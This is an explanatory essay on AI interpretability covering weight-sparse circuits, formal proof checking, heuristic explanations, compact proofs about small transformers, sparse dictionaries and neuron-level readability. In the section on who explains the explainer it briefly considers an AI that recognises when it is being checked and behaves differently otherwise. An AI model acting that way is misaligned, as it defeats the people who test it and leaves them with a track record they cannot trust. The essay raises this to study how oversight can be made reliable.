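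Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on long lists, and it made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the explanation predicted a mistake nobody had seen, it is much more convincing than if it had only fit known cases.

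These were among the easiest circuits to understand. Gao and colleagues chose three for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day of work on each. Their account of the third is only partial. OpenAI accepts in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

### What readability costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability.

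Some of this is waste that better methods could remove. But computer chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights take extra wiring and memory traffic even on specially designed hardware. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least 28,000 times as many. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems.

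A related design limits how many neurons are active instead of how many connections exist. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block active at a time. In 14 of 15 test cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons. An ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons predicted the stories equally well, so the penalty for sparsity was much smaller here, but the stories use very simple language.

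Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the two at every layer. They trained the bridges and the sparse model so that a run could start in one model, cross to the other, and still give nearly the same predictions. They then changed the quotation mark type in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

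This result is preliminary, and each test used only one hand-picked node. Bridging also gives up the main advantage of Rudin's approach, because a bridged model is a separate explanation that may misrepresent the original. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the lead author, calls having to train special models a downside that he accepts because the circuits are so clean. He doesn't present the work mainly as a way to build readable models.

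### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A weight-sparse model is still too large to read in full, so people read circuits taken from it, and those can be wrong. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main experiments on small models trained on stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to get this right over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

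In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". If the two people are always of different sexes, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. When both people were of the same sex, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in these cases.

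Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training. Drori also set the deleted parts to zero, and suspects that holding them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits. With averages, circuits in these models needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that worked reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse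 models still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not how it works with other weights.

### Hard questions about readable models

Even models that people usually call readable can raise intractable questions. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, found that some simple questions about decision trees are NP-hard.

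Rudin also recommends additive models, which compute a separate number from each feature and add the numbers up. A person can therefore draw a curve for each feature, such as income or debt. For a yes/no decision, the model compares the total with a threshold. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that computing SHAP scores for such a decision is #P-complete, even if every curve is smooth and simple. The scores depend on how many combinations of the other features would take the total past the threshold. SHAP scores for the total itself are easy to compute if the curves are smooth, because each feature contributes separately.

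If small neural networks compute the curves and the features can take any value in a range, it is also intractable in general to check whether a few facts guarantee a decision. The check requires finding the lowest point of the curve for every other feature, and a network's curve can have a very narrow dip that is hard to find. If each feature has only a few possible values, a program can find each curve's lowest point by trying them all.

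The worst case may be rare here too. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found the smallest such set of facts quickly in practice. Suppose an applicant's total is 10 points above the threshold, and changing each of four features could lower it by at most 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. The last three can lower it by only 9 points together, so the first fact alone guarantees approval. Finding the four numbers requires a verifier, because someone who plots a curve from sample points could miss a dip and wrongly believe that a decision is guaranteed. But each network the verifier checks is small and has only one input.

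These results matter little for very small models, such as the clinic's decision tree or the rules for predicting re-arrest. Rudin counts a model as simple only if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

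## The reply that machines can check what people cannot read

A model that fits on a sheet of paper can't do what a large language model does. Another reply is to keep the large model and accept an explanation that nobody can read, as long as a machine can check it. Only the checker then has to be surveyable, so that people know what it means when it accepts an explanation.

### Proofs that nobody reads

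Mathematicians already work this way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, with every step spelled out. A small program, the *kernel*, starts from a few axioms and accepts a step only if a fixed set of rules allows it. One rule is that B follows from A together with "if A then B". Much larger programs, including AI models, may search for the proof. They don't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any step they get wrong. People have to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the computer. An expert can read the kernel's code, and programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs.

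In December 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that could be stretched and bent into a sphere was also equivalent to the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus, so a single exception refutes it. Lean accepted a proof that one exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). In six accompanying papers, OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many exceptions. Someone who has read none of the papers can rely on Lean for the existence of one exception, but not for the claim that there are infinitely many.

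A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, although reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. The kernel can't check that the definitions match what was intended, so if one is slightly wrong, it may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's results on 372 open problems, released that October. Of these results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An AI may write the formal version too, as a model did for the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

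Tymoczko thought relying on a computer made mathematics partly experimental. Duede and Davey disagree in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), building on an argument by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Someone working on a long proof has to remember which steps they have already proved. They don't need to test their memory first, and using it isn't an experiment on their own brain, although they may occasionally misremember. Appel and Haken's program did the same checks they would have done by hand, and they knew what it was doing at every point. On this view, they could rely on it as they relied on their memories.

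Suppose a neural network has never made a mistake in judging whether four colours are enough for a map, and it approves every map on Appel and Haken's list. This is good evidence for the theorem, but unlike with their program, nobody knows what reasoning the network carried out, if any. Burge contrasts Appel and Haken's program with a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A strong track record is a reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey don't think it gives anyone mathematical knowledge, and they conclude the same about the network.

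If the network also writes out a formal proof, however, people can check it with a program that they do understand. Duede and Davey conclude that people then know the theorem in the same way that Appel and Haken knew theirs, even if the proof is too long to read and nobody can say how the network found it. Philosophers may dispute whether this knowledge is really free of experiment, but either way people no longer have to trust the network to trust the result.

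People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why, and a proof that nobody reads mainly helps with checking that it is true. When OpenAI announced a proof of a problem that Henry Yuen had partly solved in 2016, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed it was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do new things, which is a reason to keep human understanding central.

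### What a checker can prove about a model

The method carries over to a model when someone can state exactly what the model is supposed to do. For example, researchers have proved lower limits on how often small transformers correctly output the largest number in a list. Network verifiers can also prove that a network gives an image the same label when its pixels change slightly.

Proving that a model does not deceive people would require a mathematical definition of deception. But whether an answer deceives someone depends on what is true and what that person already believes, and the model's weights don't determine either. One could prove something narrower, such as that the model never outputs any of 500 listed sentences, but it could easily deceive people without using them.

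The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to explain networks formally, has the same problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, lists what the center's plan requires, including a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are. The researcher considers this the most neglected part and notes that no concise set of rules has ever captured morality well.

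Even when the statement is exact, proving it may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable because they need a worst-case limit for every possible interaction between the parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Together, these limits make the guarantee too loose to be useful. It is also hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, though there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

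### Best guesses instead of proofs

The center therefore wants explanations that are formal but not proofs. In these *heuristic arguments*, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) illustrate the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

About 7.85% of the whole numbers up to a million are prime. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.0785 × 0.0785 = 0.62% of the time, which gives 6,162 pairs. But they are related, so the estimate needs some corrections:

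1. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 12,324.
2. If x is not divisible by 3, then x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. The estimate falls to 9,243.
3. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring it down to about 8,135.

The true number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the argument gives a good reason to expect it.

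The presumption can also fail badly. For pairs of primes that differ by one, it again gives 6,162, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how thorough the search for such connections is.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a formal question and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. It would resemble a proof checker, except that it would always give an answer and could revise that answer later. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no program with all six.

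They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. In the twin primes example, the first correction is valid, but on its own it moves the estimate from 2,007 below the true number to 4,155 above it. Leaving out a relevant fact never makes a proof checker accept a false statement, but it can make a heuristic estimator badly wrong.

The Alignment Research Center compares explanations by adding how much each one assumes to how surprising the behaviour remains once one has the explanation, both measured in bits. Its example is a circuit with eight true/false inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible combinations of inputs, and without an explanation each output could have gone either way, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise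 to about 106 bits. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. Describing the pattern of gates that makes this happen takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

This explanation is easy to read, but the center doesn't expect explanations of large networks to be readable, and they may be as long as the network itself. If a network has memorized a list of arbitrary facts, a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total. The argument from length shows only that a faithful explanation can't be short, so it isn't an objection to this approach. Finding the explanation is still computationally difficult.

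### Whether every surprising fact has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center's hope depends on such explanations existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were threes, for example, he would expect there to be an explanation. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

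Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 10^445.

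Some circuits do have this property, such as one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short text makes the program accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no text does.

The text acts as the explanation. It does not have to prove that the circuit has the property, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

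Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version, together with an extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for networks with random weights, without claiming that it is true or false. A proof would show that the explanations exist but not how to find them, and the explanations might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The Alignment Research Center thinks a refutation could be more informative than a proof, because it might lead its researchers to give up the belief that networks are explainable in their sense.

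### Predicting a network without running it

The most concrete results so far concern a network's average output. The usual way to estimate it is to run the network on many random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate it from the weights instead. (An MLP is a network made entirely of simple layers.)

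The method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculates how each layer changes the distribution, without running the network. For example, if a unit's incoming sum follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, replacing its negative values with zero raises the average to about 0.40. The method also tracks how the units' values vary together, in pairs or in larger groups. For a layer of 256 units, the averages and pairwise relationships alone come to about 33,000 numbers, so the resulting explanation is for a program to use rather than for a person to read.

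With the same amount of computing, the best versions had a squared error about a thousandth as large as sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth as large for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, though the proof covers only certain activation functions.

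The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including one such event. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to show up in testing.

These guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Wu and colleagues expect that methods for trained networks will need information about how training shaped the weights. In 2026, the center and AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, ran a contest to improve the method, again on random networks. They say that developing methods for trained networks is the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

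The finished weights may also not reveal what the explanation needs. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would not help explain the network. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. It suggests the record might be a series of programs that produce the network, each longer but faster than the last. It admits it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

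### Descriptions written by other models

Other researchers have AI models write explanations in ordinary language. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method has three steps:

1. Show a language model some passages of text, along with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
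2. Give a language model the description and other passages, and ask it to predict the activations.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

Suppose the description is "responds to fruit", and the passage is "She ate a ripe mango". If the predictions for the five words are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the actual activations are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 9, the score is 0.98. But the neuron might also respond to tennis, and nobody could tell this from the score unless some of the passages mentioned tennis.

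Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. In the 2026 tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, most individual weights likewise had no reliable rule, even in sparse models. A low score could mean either that the part has no short description or that the model writing the descriptions missed it.

Automation also produces more text than anyone can read. Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 20 words each would take over six million words, and today's largest models are far bigger. In practice, another AI would have to read the descriptions and report what mattered.

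### Who explains the explainer

If people rely on one AI to explain another, they need a reason to trust the AI giving the explanation. If they use a third AI to explain that one, they need a reason to trust the third.

The regress can stop at a program that people understand, as it does with Lean's kernel. Neuron scores can be checked in a similar way, because the network supplies the actual activations and comparing the predictions with them is simple arithmetic. A high score therefore shows that the predictions were good on those passages, whichever models wrote the description and made the predictions. It doesn't show that a person would make the same predictions from the description, because two similar models might share an unusual reading of it.

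People could also trust an AI that has often been right in cases they could check, as they might trust Burge's genius. People rely on most experts this way, and it may be enough to guard against ordinary errors. But a good track record is much weaker evidence if the AI might recognize when people are checking and behave differently the rest of the time.

The Alignment Research Center tries to avoid relying on track records. Its rule is never to assume that a model, or any part of it, will behave in unseen cases as it has in observed ones. A heuristic estimator would be a fixed program that people could study and use to evaluate an explanation without trusting its author. But someone, probably another AI, would still have to choose which arguments to give it, and a selection of valid arguments can produce a misleading estimate, as the first correction for twin primes does. The center hopes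 to get reliable estimates by searching thoroughly for structure, but it has no general test for whether a search has been thorough enough.

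## How far trained networks can be compressed

How long an explanation has to be depends on how far the network can be compressed. The theorems about length rule out a short, faithful explanation only if what the model has learned has no short description, and they don't establish whether this is true of any real network. A readable explanation could be nearly complete if a language model's trillions of weights mostly express a few thousand general rules, but it would leave out most of what the model has learned if the weights hold billions of unrelated details. People who accept the same theorems can therefore disagree widely about how complete a readable explanation can be.

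Finding a short description that works shows that a network is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is incompressible, because no general procedure can tell whether a shorter description exists.

### Proofs about a very small network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation of a small network by using it to prove a minimum accuracy. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a minimum with far less calculation. The explanation is better the more calculation it saves and the closer the guaranteed minimum is to the true accuracy.

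Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting weights, on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The model copies information from all four numbers, but each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 17, 50, 3, 42, then 50 gets about 20,000 times as much attention as 42, and the model outputs 50. The task is harder when the numbers are close. If the input is 50 and three 49s, 50 gets only 53% of the attention.

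The longest proof ignores all this and runs the model on each of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

A shorter proof relies on two properties of the model: the order of the numbers hardly matters, and the model averages what it copies. Because of the averaging, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. For 17, 50, 3, 42, it is enough to check inputs that contain only 50, 42 and 17, and inputs that contain only 50, 42 and 3. The last number, 42, appears in both because it also affects the output directly. That leaves fewer than 262,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number to check. If a check fails, the proof counts the model's answer to the original input as wrong, even though it may be right.

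Even shorter proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so these proofs treat them alike, assuming each does as much harm as the worst of them. Of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, 100 are variants of this approach.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
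| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 61.0% |

The first shortcut cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. With further shortcuts, the guarantee falls quickly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a strong guarantee and a short proof as being in tension, so a better explanation is one that improves the guarantee without lengthening the proof, or shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee. Gross and colleagues saw signs of this among proofs of the same length, where the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. Some networks therefore seem to compress better than others, even when they do the same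 task about equally well.

The guarantee also depends on how the proof handles worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds a number y, between 0 and 63, to a score, and another part subtracts it. The net effect is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately assumes that y is 0 in the first part and 63 in the second, so its lower bound on the net effect is −63. Gross and colleagues tightened such bounds by moving the average effect of a shared number from one part to the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee drops to 34.9%.

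### Structureless error

The trick works because the two parts have something in common. A harder problem is what Gross and colleagues call *structureless* error, small deviations from the explanation that follow no known pattern.

The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of weights. One pattern, attention rising with the size of the number, dominates the product, and replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with its own main pattern would save more work. Each replacement causes only a small error, but the proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

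Worst-case error can grow quickly with depth. If every layer can double the error it receives and adds up to 0.01 of its own, the worst-case error after ten layers is 10.23, over a thousand times that of a single layer. In a real network the errors may mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why they do, and in those cases a short proof can't account for the cancellation. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments, like those of the Alignment Research Center, which funded their work.

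The network's behaviour can be compressed, since the sentence "it outputs the largest number" agrees with the average model on 99.92% of inputs. A proof that guarantees this behaviour is harder to compress. Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers each proof has to take from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them. Even the best proofs needed about 4,000, roughly half the number of weights in the model. One reason is that they found no efficient way to check the copying step without computing a table of 64 × 64 entries.

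### Later work on small networks

Progress since then has been slow. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation alone yielded a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which they also describe, found that networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, use one layer to approximate an integral. With that insight, the time needed to compute a limit on the error grows only linearly.

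Even a network with a few hundred weights can be hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers think they more or less fully understand a version with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers. Despite substantial effort, they have not fully understood a version with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten.

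The researchers worked out 5 of the trained network's 16 units. One tracks the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and the errors from treating weak connections as zero matter more in the more complicated units. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But it has 22 units, and most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in it. The task therefore has a short algorithm, but the trained network may be doing something messier. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still called such networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

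The center counts a network as fully understood only if the explanation leaves no more bits of surprise than training used to choose the weights. The explanation of a 10-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers came to about 40 bits and almost exactly predicted the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Nobody has come close to meeting this standard for a language model.

### What dictionaries and graphs leave out

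Researchers who study language models usually settle for partial descriptions, such as the *sparse dictionary* produced by a sparse autoencoder. Each entry in the dictionary, or feature, is a fixed pattern of activations that ideally stands for one concept. The model's activations at any moment are roughly the sum of a few entries, each multiplied by a strength. For a sentence about a bridge in fog, the sum might include the entries for bridges and bad weather. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If each entry is a list of 1,000 numbers, the largest dictionary contains 34 billion numbers for a single layer, so it makes the layer easier to read but doesn't shorten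 its description.

An *attribution graph* shows how features lead to one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute built from features, run it on a prompt, draw arrows from each feature to the later ones it affects, and remove the weakest arrows. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Anything the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. When Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025, its researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only part of the computation.

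Newer methods also leave a lot out. Anthropic's J-lens, from 2026, picks out patterns in a model's activations that correspond to words the model has not written. According to a passage that Pranav Viswanath quotes in a forum comment, these patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath found that activity outside those patterns still affected what the model did.

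Some of the apparent complexity may come from the dictionary instead of the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce compact proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary shared by several layers. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total contribution from all features. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the middle layer's recovered performance, compared with 10% in the ordinary crosscoder.

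The proof still fails for the model as a whole. It gives a meaningful limit on the error within one layer, but the limits grow so much from layer to layer that the final one is useless. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with a single layer.

Readable features are also weaker evidence of compression than they seem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. A dictionary's readability is weak evidence of what a trained network learned unless the dictionary does clearly better on that network than on a random one.

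### Readable neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. They estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata started, had found only about 1.7% of them interpretable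 by its most generous measure.

Much of the change comes from how one counts a neuron's jobs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history connects these texts, though someone who saw only the final list might call them unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

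Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with more detailed tests on a newer Qwen model that uses only some groups of its weights at a time:

- They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected groups and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.
- They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions. From a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text.
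- They had a model predict a neuron's strong activations from its description. Using the predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

The last test is the most informative because it checks whether a description can replace the neuron, but it replaces only one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced every neuron at once, the errors might cancel or build up through the layers, and the 73% figure doesn't show which.

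A 2.9% rise in loss also has a larger effect than it sounds. If the loss started at 2, the model now gives the right token a probability about 6% lower on typical text.

Later in November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

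Critics accept much of this but question how widely it applies. The forum user testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used, and would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the situations where someone needs it.

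*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models tested. The paper also found that the 7.8% figure for the model Goodfire used leaves out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included and all the neurons ranked together, the model needed 12%.

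### Clear parts and a long book

Both sides could be right, because a network can be too large to survey even if each of its parts is readable. With a 20-word description for each of the 286,000 neurons, the account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would fill over 10,000 pages. At the same length per entry, a 34-million-entry dictionary for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would fill over 1.2 million. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the parts of language models, listed 8.6 million neurons from just nine models in November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Describing them all would take about 320,000 pages and still leave out how the neurons work together.

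These figures overstate how much a reader needs to answer a narrow question. Most of the 286,000 neurons probably have little to do with why the model wrote "Austin" instead of "Houston", and a small circuit may be enough to explain that choice. The figures better indicate how long a description would be if it accounted for nearly everything the model does on a token, which is closer to what the length theorems are about.

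### Facts, algorithms and the remainder

The length of the book matters less than what fills it. A trained network probably contains at least three kinds of content.

*Facts learned from data* can't be shortened much, but if they are well organized, people can look them up as they would in an encyclopedia. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the facts one person has learned would fill over 11 million pages, which is about 30 gigabytes. That is only about 1% of a three-terabyte file of weights, though a language model surely stores many more facts than a person does. It is uncertain how well organized a network's own storage is. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so the facts are scattered. But they also found that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, which makes the facts readable.

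*General algorithms* may be short. Examples include attending to the largest number and copying it, and the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for closing quotation marks. A short algorithm can apply to an unlimited number of inputs, so explaining it shortens the description of a network's behavior far more than explaining a single fact does.

The *unstructured remainder* is the part of a network in which no one has found a pattern. Some of it needs no explanation because it has little effect on accuracy. For example, when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on the numbers' positions, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. The remainder is hard to explain when it affects the output, as the other 11 units in the 432-weight network may.

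Nobody knows how large each share is in a large language model. Several measurements would help:

- *The total.* Researchers can shrink a file of weights as far as possible while keeping the outputs nearly the same. The smallest file that works sets an upper limit on the length of a full description.
- *Facts.* They can train models on invented facts, such as random birth dates for made-up people, and count how many bits the models recall per weight. A date chosen at random from a century takes about 15 bits. Extensive questioning of a real model would then give a rough count of the facts it holds, to compare with the total.
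- *Algorithms.* They can replace parts of a network with short programs or written rules, many at once, and test the result on new kinds of input. The share of performance that survives is the share that the rules explain.
- *The remainder.* They can scramble everything that the known facts and rules don't cover. If performance hardly changes, it was harmless noise. If performance collapses, either the model depends on something with no short description or the search has missed a pattern.

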